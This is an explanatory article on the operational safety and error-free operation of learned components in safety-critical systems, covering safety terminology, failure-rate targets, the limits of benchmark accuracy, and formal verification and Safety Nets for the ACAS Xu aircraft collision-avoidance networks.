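# Operational safety and error-free operation of AI components in transport, aerospace and energy systems

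## What the two goals mean and why benchmark accuracy does not measure them

Operational safety and error-free operation are two goals of engineers who build artificial intelligence into trains, cars, aircraft, power grids and other machinery that can hurt people. A system is operationally safe if it keeps the risk of harm to people, property and the environment below an accepted level in actual use. A component operates without error if it produces the output its specification requires for every input in its permitted conditions. These conditions, such as weather, speed and place, are called its operational design domain (ODD).

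The difficulty lies with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A typical example is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled photographs until it detects the pedestrians marked in them. Learned components now detect obstacles for trains, drive taxis and advise grid operators, and manufacturers are preparing them for aircraft. Researchers usually grade them by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with known answers. High accuracy is a good sign, but it does not measure either of the two goals.

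### How the goals come apart

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies, defines the basic terms of safety engineering, drawing on the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51. Harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown can be compared with a steady run of car crashes. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted more risk than any airline passenger would today. A system is safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. To make a system safe, engineers list the hazards (the ways it could cause harm), estimate the probability and severity of each, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. A safety case is the structured argument, with evidence,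 that the system is safe for a stated use.

That definition does not require correct outputs, so a system can stay safe even if one of its components often makes mistakes. For example, the camera software in a warehouse vehicle might often mistake shadows for people. Each time, the vehicle stops, waits and moves on, losing only time. Failing to detect a person is more serious, but designers can provide for that too. They can add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the learned component or its inputs during operation. When the monitor detects a problem, a simpler function or manoeuvre, called a fallback, brings the vehicle to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For a warehouse vehicle or a train, standing still is usually a safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state immediately, so errors there are harder to handle safely.

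In the opposite case, a component follows its specification exactly, but the specification is wrong or has gaps. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers this under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". It happens when the system meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or somebody misuses it in a foreseeable way, even though no part has failed. Learned components are especially prone to this problem because nobody writes a full specification for them. The National Academies point out that the training examples serve as the specification instead. No one can collect an example of every possible input, so that specification always has gaps.

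Benchmark labels also contain mistakes. Crowd workers labelled the objects in the photographs that make up ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition, whose usual version has 1,000 classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained team relabelled the validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show no object from any class. The team traced one photograph, labelled "Saharan horned viper", to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake is a sidewinder, a different species that looks almost the same. A network that misidentifies it as a Saharan horned viper therefore meets the benchmark's specification.

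Engineers check the two goals separately. They verify that a component meets its specification and validate that the finished system serves its intended safety purpose. A benchmark test is at best a partial verification, and errors in its labels make the result less reliable.

Both goals concern accidents, not attacks. Frank Köster, the founding director of the Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguishes operational safety from security, meaning protection against external attacks, in DLR's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). His institute works on both, and the fields listed in DLR's *Safety-critical AI applications* (transport, energy and aerospace) need both. A failure rate describes how often ordinary use and bad luck produce a dangerous event, but an attacker causes failures deliberately. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a network from 2012, classified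 a school bus as an ostrich after a change to the photograph that was too small for the human eye to notice. Random photographs would hardly ever contain that change, but an attacker can compute it. Aviation's safety definitions make a similar distinction. In the version that the training firm Sofema Aviation (2023) reproduces, the outside events that can endanger an aircraft include bird strikes and cabin fires but not sabotage.

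### Faults, integrity levels and target rates

In aviation, a failure is an occurrence after which a part can no longer function as intended, whether it stops working or works wrongly. Random faults strike individual hardware parts at unpredictable times. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a memory bit that flips. Systematic faults come from human mistakes or defective tools during development, so they are present in every copy of the product from the start and take effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. A second computer protects against a flipped bit in the first, but not against a programming mistake that both share. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together.

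The rigour required of developers depends on the integrity level, which is graded by the harm a failure could do. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which railway engineers also use. The levels for cars are ASIL A to D, and those for aviation are design assurance levels (DAL) from E up to A. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. Applying SIL to aircraft is a loose use of the term because, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note, aviation standards do not take IEC 61508 as their reference.

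For a function in continuous use, each level sets a range for the failure rate, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. At SIL 4 the rate is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, and each level below it allows ten times as many failures. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues calculate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour amounts to one dangerous failure in about 114,155 years. An hourly rate makes little sense for protective functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown. For these, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not act when needed. At SIL 4 this probability must be below one in 10,000.

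Aviation regulators classify failure conditions by their probability per flight hour, using terms reproduced by Sofema Aviation (2024). A condition is probable above 10⁻⁵, remote between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, extremely remote between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, and extremely improbable at 10⁻⁹ or less. Catastrophic failure conditions must be extremely improbable, meaning that nobody expects them to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type.

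According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European guidance text, regulators began with a combined target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all the failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Nobody could check that total before analysing every system on the aircraft, so the regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. That figure limits how often one kind of catastrophic failure may occur on one aircraft, not how often a component may produce a wrong output.

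Software has no failure rate in this calculation. Programs do not wear out, and their faults are all systematic, so standards such as DO-178C, for aviation software, do not assign them one. These standards aim for the absence of errors, which developers pursue by writing down the requirements, linking each one to code and tests, and submitting the results to independent review. Higher levels require more of this work. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, likewise treats development assurance separately from the calculation of probabilities.

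A learned component fits neither scheme well. Its errors are systematic, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. They appear random because the inputs vary unpredictably. Yet reviewers cannot trace a wrong answer to a requirement or a line of code. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues report that existing standards had not recommended AI techniques for safety-critical systems, and the National Academies add that some explicitly forbid certain uses.

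### The comparison of 97.0% with 10⁻⁹

The National Academies reported that the best computer-vision algorithm classified 97.0% of ImageNet's images correctly, while a safety-critical system commonly has to reach an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999% correct. Existing machine-learning methods cannot close that gap alone, so engineers have to design systems that meet the target even though the learned component does not. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania made the same comparison when the Academies presented their report, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

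The conclusion is sound, but the two numbers are not comparable, and the 97.0% overstates the network's accuracy. It comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), a paper on how to enlarge neural networks efficiently. The figure is the top-5 accuracy of the paper's largest network, EfficientNet-B7, which counts an answer as correct if the labelled class is among the network's five best guesses. A braking system needs a single answer, and EfficientNet-B7's first guess matched the label for only 84.3% of the images. That is an error rate of 15.7%, about five times the 3.0% that the comparison implies.

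The record was higher than 97.0%, even by the top-5 measure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2017 ImageNet contest had a top-5 error of 2.25%, compared with about 5% for a trained human. Tan and Le's table lists the same network, SENet, at only 96.2% correct because they left out results that combine several networks or several crops of each image. In another chapter, the National Academies instead compare an ImageNet error rate of 5%, which they call excellent, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They write that target as 99.99999999%, which has one nine too many. These discrepancies don't bring the algorithm close to the target, but they show how loosely people make the comparison.

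Faulty labels also distort benchmark accuracy. If about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, a classifier that recognised every object correctly would score only about 88% on single answers. When Volkov and colleagues rescored existing models on the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained networks and by 5 to 6% for multimodal language models, partly because the new scoring accepts any of several valid labels. The effect is larger on hard images. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 42% and 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images flagged as mislabeled, so close to half of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels.

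### From images to hours

Accuracy is measured per image, while a failure rate is measured per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know how many images the component handles in an hour, which errors are dangerous, how long they last, and how the rest of the system responds to them. For example, a camera that delivers ten images (frames) a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a detector misses an obstacle in 3% of frames, and an obstacle is always in view, it makes 1,080 misses an hour. Not every miss causes a crash, because a single missed frame lasts a tenth of a second and the next frame may correct it.

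Suppose, then, that harm occurs only if the detector misses the same obstacle in three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of this in any given run of three frames is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 37,000. At 36,000 frames an hour that still makes roughly one triple miss per hour. But the remedy looks cheap. If the braking distance leaves time for nine frames, harm requires nine misses in a row, and the expected number of such runs falls to 0.03⁹ × 36,000, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A detector that fails on 3% of frames has met the aviation target, and all it took was nine tenths of a second.

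This result is not credible because it treats the frames as independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. The National Academies list fog, rain, snow, smoke, low light, distance and gaps in the training data among the reasons vision systems miss objects, and most of these last longer than one frame. For example, a system that misses a pedestrian in the first frame because its training data contained no such costume is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the ninth.

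If the detector still misses 3% of frames overall, but has a 90% chance of missing a frame when it missed the one before, the probability of three misses in a row becomes 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 2.4%. That is 900 times the earlier value. The probability of nine in a row is still 1.3%. The 90% is illustrative, and the real figure depends on the detector and the scene. Accuracy per frame is 97% in both calculations, so it does not measure how errors cluster, which determines whether the vehicle stops.

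The same caution applies to extra sensors. The National Academies recommend radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as safeguards for when camera-based recognition fails. They help a great deal, but engineers can multiply two sensors' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss only to the extent that the sensors fail independently. Dense fog, for example, can weaken a camera and a lidar at once.

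A benchmark also does not measure how a component's output affects its next input. When a car steers by camera, a wrong output changes the steering, which changes the view, and the camera may soon produce images unlike any in the training data. Engineers call the component, together with the machine and surroundings that its outputs change, a closed loop. Errors in such a loop can shrink or grow, and testing on a fixed set of photographs cannot show which will happen. The National Academies point in particular to controllers trained by trial and error, which can be highly effective and still make a system unstable.

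### What an average hides

Accuracy gives every image the same weight, so confusing two species of snake counts as much as overlooking a child. If a pedestrian appears in one frame out of a thousand, a detector that never reports a pedestrian is correct on 99.9% of the frames and raises no false alarms. To avoid such results, the National Academies want developers to divide the ODD into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and to demand lower error rates in scenarios where an error would do more harm.

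Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training data, accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. This improves benchmark accuracy but can make a system less safe in traffic, where many of the rare cases are the dangerous ones.

Conditions in service also differ from those in testing. Engineers call a mismatch between the training data and the data in service a distribution shift, and the National Academies trace it to three causes. First, the training data may cover part of the ODD poorly. A system that has learned stop signs from clear photographs, for example, will have trouble with the same signs in harsh weather. Second, developers may use simulated data because real examples of rare and dangerous scenes are hard to collect, and the simulator may differ from reality. Third, the mix of cases may change. A diagnostic system trained at a university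 hospital can do worse at a veterans' hospital, even if it handles each type of patient as well as before, because the types it handles badly are more common there.

A network can even score well by relying on irrelevant features of its input. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Its accuracy stays high as long as the test photographs also show bears in snow, and the defect appears only when the system is given a photograph of a dog in snow.

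### How much testing would be enough

An engineer might reply to all this by dropping the benchmark and running the whole system in real conditions until its record settles the question. Elementary statistics shows how long that takes. Let *p* be the unknown probability that the system fails in one trial, and suppose that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

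(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With any larger *p*, the clean record would have been a stroke of luck with odds worse than one in twenty.

Tan and Le also tested their networks on 100,000 images whose labels the contest organisers do not publish. If a network made no errors on that set, its error probability would be below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per image at 95% confidence. At 36,000 frames an hour, that bound still allows about one error an hour.

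If each hour counts as one trial, demonstrating a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour requires three billion hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That would take one system about 340,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running nonstop about 34 years. A single failure during those *n* hours raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n* and lengthens the programme by more than half.

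Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are independent, that they sample the conditions in which the system will be used, and that the system stays the same throughout. A retrained network is strictly a new system, so its trial count restarts at zero unless the developers can argue that the earlier results still apply.

Testing can support more modest claims. A hundred systems need to run for about four months without failure to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the mileage of a large fleet can be enough to estimate how often ordinary crashes occur. Airlines fly so much that they can measure very low rates after the fact. The fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which, according to the National Academies, means a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. No developer has such a record before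 a new system enters service. Evidence about rare catastrophes therefore has to come at least partly from other sources, such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that a property holds for all inputs in a defined set) or a monitor and fallback simple enough for engineers to assess in the traditional way.

### Four research goals for learned components

Based on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, the National Academies asked researchers to give learned components four qualities that an accuracy score does not capture. The first is uncertainty quantification, which means that the component reports how uncertain each output is, so that the vehicle can act on a high-confidence output and slow down or look again after a low-confidence one. These reports must be calibrated, so that of all the outputs assigned 99% confidence, 99% should be right. One technique, conformal prediction,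 returns a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, say 0.99. At that setting it allows one error in a hundred, which is seven orders of magnitude more than 10⁻⁹ and is again per image, not per hour. The guarantee also depends on calibration data that resemble the data in service. A developer who tried to confirm a far smaller error probability by counting errors would again face the limit of 3/*n*.

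Traceability and explanation mean that engineers can follow an output error back to the training data that caused it or to operation outside the permitted conditions. Existing tools mark the image regions or training examples that influenced an output. They can show, for example, that a network relies on the snow in an image rather than the bear. But these tools require a lot of manual work, and the National Academies list scalable methods as an open research gap.

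Under competence modelling, the component should detect when an input lies outside what it has learned, such as an X-ray showing a disease absent from its training set. This may be the hardest of the goals to test. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not represent the feature that distinguishes a new kind of object from familiar ones. Developers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they have thought of, and the National Academies concede that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble the ones it will encounter. Detectors of departures from the ODD have a related weakness, because they often rely on learned components that also make errors.

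Robustness, finally, is accurate performance under a known range of disturbances. On RobustBench, a benchmark for deliberate attacks on image classifiers, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% when the committee wrote. Mathematicians can describe an attack as a small change to each pixel and, for small networks, prove that no such change alters the answer. Fog and snow do not fit that description, so such a proof gives no assurance about a detector in bad weather.

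## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking a neural network against a complete table

Most learned components lack a complete specification, but collision avoidance between aircraft nearly has one. For ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, engineers calculated the best advice for a dense grid of possible encounters and stored the results in a table. When researchers later trained neural networks to replace the table, they could compare the two entry by entry. This comparison does not show whether aircraft that follow the networks' advice stay apart, which is harder to establish.

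### A decision process solved in advance

Large airliners carry TCAS II, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. It often raises false alarms. Its intended successor is ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xa gives vertical advice, and ACAS Xu also advises turns.

The early version of ACAS Xu that researchers have studied most takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, the system selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

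The selection comes from a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out the calculation. Every combination of a state *s* and an advisory *a* has a score *Q*(*s*, *a*), initially zero, which a computer updates again and again by the rule

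*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

*R* is the immediate reward. It is negative for near collisions. It is also negative for alerts and reversed instructions, to avoid turning aircraft needlessly. *T* is the probability that state *s*′ follows a second later. The sum covers all such states, and the maximum is the score of the best advisory in each. The factor γ gives later rewards less weight. Once the scores stop changing, the advisory with the highest score in each state is the best one according to the model.

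The resulting tables are too large for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a DLR study, puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the horizontal ACAS Xu table by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 GB, while recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The best-known version has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six hidden layers, and together they need less than 3 MB. The networks remain experimental. The industry standards for ACAS Xa (2018) and ACAS Xu (2020) build on the table-based logic, so equipment built to them looks up its advice instead of computing it with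 a neural network.

### How Reluplex proves a property of a network

A network gives an output for every input, including those between the table's entries, so test runs cannot cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that can prove statements about all these inputs at once, and reports trying it on the 45 networks.

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and then applies the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*) (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active if it passes its value on and inactive if it outputs zero. If engineers knew the state of every neuron, they could reduce the network to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called simplex solves quickly. But the states depend on the input, so engineers don't know them.

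Reluplex searches for a counterexample to a property of the network. The user enters the network's equations, the limits of the input region, and the negation of the property as constraints. If the algorithm finds values that satisfy all these constraints, they describe an input for which the property fails. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds for every input in the region.

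Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has one input *x*, two hidden neurons and one output *y*. Let *a* and *b* be the neurons' values before the ReLU, and *A* and *B* their values after it. The network's equations are

*a* = *x*,  *b* = −*x*,  *A* = max(0, *a*),  *B* = max(0, *b*),  *y* = *A* + *B*.

The output is therefore the absolute value of *x*. (The paper describes it as always identical to the input, which is true only when *x* is not negative.)

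Suppose the claim is that *y* stays below 0.5 whenever *x* lies between 0 and 1. The search looks for an *x* in that range for which *y* is at least 0.5. It starts with all values at zero and repairs one violated constraint at a time. It first raises *y* to 0.5. Now *y* = *A* + *B* no longer holds, so it raises *A* to 0.5. This violates *A* = max(0, *a*), so it raises *a* to 0.5, then raises *x* to 0.5 to match, and finally lowers *b* to −0.5. *B* can stay at zero, because max(0, −0.5) is zero. All constraints now hold, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample to the claim.

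A proof usually takes more. Take the true claim that *y* stays below 1.5 whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1, whose opposite is that *y* is at least 1.5. Looked at separately, *A* and *B* can each reach 1, so their sum might reach 2, and the limits alone do not rule out a counterexample. The algorithm then splits on the first neuron:

- If it is active, *x* is at least 0. Then *b* is at most 0, *B* is 0, and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1.
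- If it is inactive, *x* is at most 0. Then *A* is 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is again at most 1.

*y* cannot reach 1.5 in either case, so the claim holds for every input in the range. One split was enough for the two neurons because fixing the state of the first also fixed the state of the second.

Reluplex is practical because it can avoid most case splits, in which a neuron's active and inactive states are checked separately. With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex postpones each split until it has tried to repair the same neuron five times, and it keeps tightening the limits on all values. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to settle the rest. This is not guaranteed, because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

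The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on most or all of the 45.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours |
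| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
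| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. The runs that finished took about 244 hours of computing, and property 1 alone required 1.5 million splits. On eight much simpler problems, the best general-purpose solver finished three within four hours each, while Reluplex finished all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

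The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. On property 8, the search found an input for which the network disagreed with the table. The developers had already seen this defect in simulations and planned to fix it by retraining. On property 2, the proof tool exposed a mistake in the property itself. The failures were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away.

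To save time, the program that produced the proofs calculated with rounded (floating-point) numbers. It measured the accumulated rounding error and restored its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct verdict. The same kind of analysis has since been used in other fields, for example to study the worst-case errors of neural networks that model power grids.

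### From single answers to whole encounters

Property 3 shows that a proof about one output can mean little for safety. It covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, when the unmanned aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The distance between them shrinks by over 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, so the network's advice is correct but comes too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to prevent a collision.

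Proving that aircraft stay apart requires closed-loop verification, which follows an encounter from the moment the intruder comes into range through a long series of advisories, each of which changes the next input. The proof must rule out a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Julian and Kochenderfer carried out such proofs in 2019 for two simplified systems that they released as open source, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They divided the possible encounters into small cells, 653,600 for the vertical system and 74.1 million for the horizontal one. For each cell, they used the verification tool ReluVal to determine every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside it. From these advisories and the equations of flight, they calculated second by second which cells the aircraft could reach. If the set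 of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, the system is safe for all future time. The horizontal analysis took 227 hours of processor time, and the vertical one took less than six.

The method is conservative because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. A proof of safety therefore holds for the real networks, as long as the aircraft move within the assumed limits. If the method finds a collision, the networks may still be safe, because that collision may exist only in the approximation.

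Both systems passed under narrow assumptions. In the vertical case, the intruder flew level and the pilot accelerated at almost exactly the advised rate. The proof still held when the acceleration deviated by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the smallest separation fell from 390 to 101 feet. It did not hold at 6 feet per second squared. Pilot delays of up to three seconds were a bigger problem, because the network could repeatedly reverse its advice while the pilot was still following an older instruction. This made near collisions possible until the researchers added a rule against repeated reversals.

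The horizontal proof was more fragile. In it, the intruder flew in a straight line at 185 feet per second and the other aircraft flew at 200, and the smallest separation was 1,046 feet. Slight deviations in the turn rates broke the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to raise alerts more readily, and the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position measurements were wrong by up to 5%.

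The networks in these proofs matched the advisories in their source tables for only 94.9% of entries in the vertical system and 97.9% in the horizontal one. The proofs still succeeded, because a different advisory is often good enough to keep the aircraft apart.

### The early ACAS Xu networks are unsafe

The simplified horizontal system fixes the speeds of both aircraft, while the original 45 networks cover speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the unmanned aircraft and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. This range made a closed-loop proof much harder. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempted such a proof but found collisions.

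Every assumption in the analysis favours the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the unmanned aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The analysis also checks for collisions only at one-second intervals. A real system has to tolerate manoeuvring intruders, noisy measurements and delays, so there is little reason to think a system that fails under these assumptions would be safe in harder conditions.

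The method works backwards in time from all possible near collisions, divided into about 1.27 million blocks by position, heading, speed, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing their relative altitude. For each block, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. It rounds those earlier states to a grid, runs the network on each grid point, and keeps only the points where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision. It then repeats the process for the second before that, and so on. If no earlier states remain, the block is harmless. If the earlier states reach a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

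Because of the rounding, such a path might not exist for the real networks. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path without rounding and refined the grid if the aircraft missed each other. They did not have to refine it for the full range of speeds. The first real counterexamples usually appeared within a minute.

In one especially damaging case, an unmanned aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (about 68 knots), and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots). The published starting positions imply that they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both kept flying straight. Seven seconds into the encounter, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for most of the next minute. These bring the aircraft round by almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 feet apart.

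In other cases the advice comes too late. In one encounter the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the slow aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining the networks. Another collision seems to come from how the network represents angles. Just before the collision, the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees, which are distant numbers for the same direction, and the advice jumps from weak left to strong right.

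A 68-knot drone and a 650-knot jet are an unusual pair, but both speeds are within the range the designers trained the networks for. The search also found a near collision with the unmanned aircraft flying much faster, at 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions, but only for the rounded version of the system. One proof covers unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and took 32 minutes. Another took about a minute and fixes both aircraft at the speeds used in the 2019 horizontal proof.

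Simulation would have been a poor way to find these cases. Developers had evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure by preventing many collisions, even if it causes a few new ones. Bak and Tran repeated the experiment a hundred times under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. None of those near collisions involved an unmanned aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

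Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their result does not show whether the fault arose in training or was already in the table. This distinction is important for the next approach.

### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

A simple way to deal with a network that sometimes disagrees with its table is to keep a list of the disagreements. Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed this combination for ACAS Xu in 2021 under the name Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues have since built Safety Nets for the open-source horizontal and vertical systems and released the code. The construction has four steps:

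1. Split the table into parts. The horizontal system has 40 of them, each with 53,792 grid points, and the vertical system has nine, each with about 4.05 million.
2. Train one network per part on all of its entries. There is no separate test set, because the network will never have to deal with anything else. Overfitting, normally a defect, is welcome.
3. Run the finished network on every grid point and store each point where its advisory differs from the table's, together with the right advisory.
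4. In flight, round the measured state to the nearest grid point and look it up in the list of exceptions. If it is there, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, run the network.

The combined system then agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, although a worse network makes the list longer. The researchers compared networks of different shapes and found the shortest lists with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons. Training the networks to pick the best advisory and ignore the scores of the others also helped, shortening the typical list for small networks by a factor of ten or more.

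| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in all parts | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Safety Net in total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit into 512 MB. The aircraft needs one answer per second, and on a desktop processor the horizontal system took 20 millionths of a second per answer and the vertical one took 46. An avionics computer would be slower, but even one 20,000 times slower would answer in time.

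Christensen and colleagues describe the storage saving as almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system and slightly more than one for the vertical system. These figures compare the Safety Nets with the 4 GiB table that ACAS X would need, which is much larger than the tables they reproduce. Julian and Kochenderfer give the sizes of the corresponding open-source tables as 40.6 MB for the horizontal system and 1.22 GB for the vertical system. The Safety Nets are smaller than these tables by factors of roughly eight and five, respectively.

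Even this comparison favors the Safety Nets, because the original tables hold a score for every advisory, whereas a Safety Net returns only the best one. At one byte per grid point, a plain list of the best advisories would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets. The researchers estimate that a more economical format for the exceptions would shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. But there are only nine possible advisories, so the plain list needs only half a byte per grid point, or about 17 MiB, and the neural network still saves no space at this scale.

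Dropping the scores also has a drawback. Julian and Kochenderfer kept them because systems like ACAS X use them to choose an advisory when several intruders are nearby. A system that has only the best advisory for each intruder cannot determine which compromise would be the least bad.

### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues claim that the network's output is correct at every grid point in the discretised input space. In that sense the claim is sound, and stronger than any accuracy measured on a sample, because they checked every point. They argue that the complete comparison meets several of Europe's certification objectives for learned components by construction. How much it contributes to safety depends on how the network behaves away from the grid points and on whether the table is correct.

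Aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The horizontal grid has a point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding to the nearest point can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 21,000 feet away, that moves its assumed position sideways by about 1,650 feet, more than three times the distance that counts as a near collision. The distances are also coarse at long range, where the last three grid points are at 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet. The original table-based systems interpolate between the scores of the surrounding grid points. A Safety Net uses only the nearest point, so it can give different advice from the original system even though the two agree at every grid point.

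The advantage of rounding is that the network receives only inputs that have been checked, which rules out unexpected outputs between the grid points. In the 2021 version, Damour and colleagues instead used formal verification to show that the network agreed with the table throughout small boxes of continuous inputs, and stored the boxes where the proof failed. This covers the space between grid points, but they did this only for fixed speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous inputs for future work.

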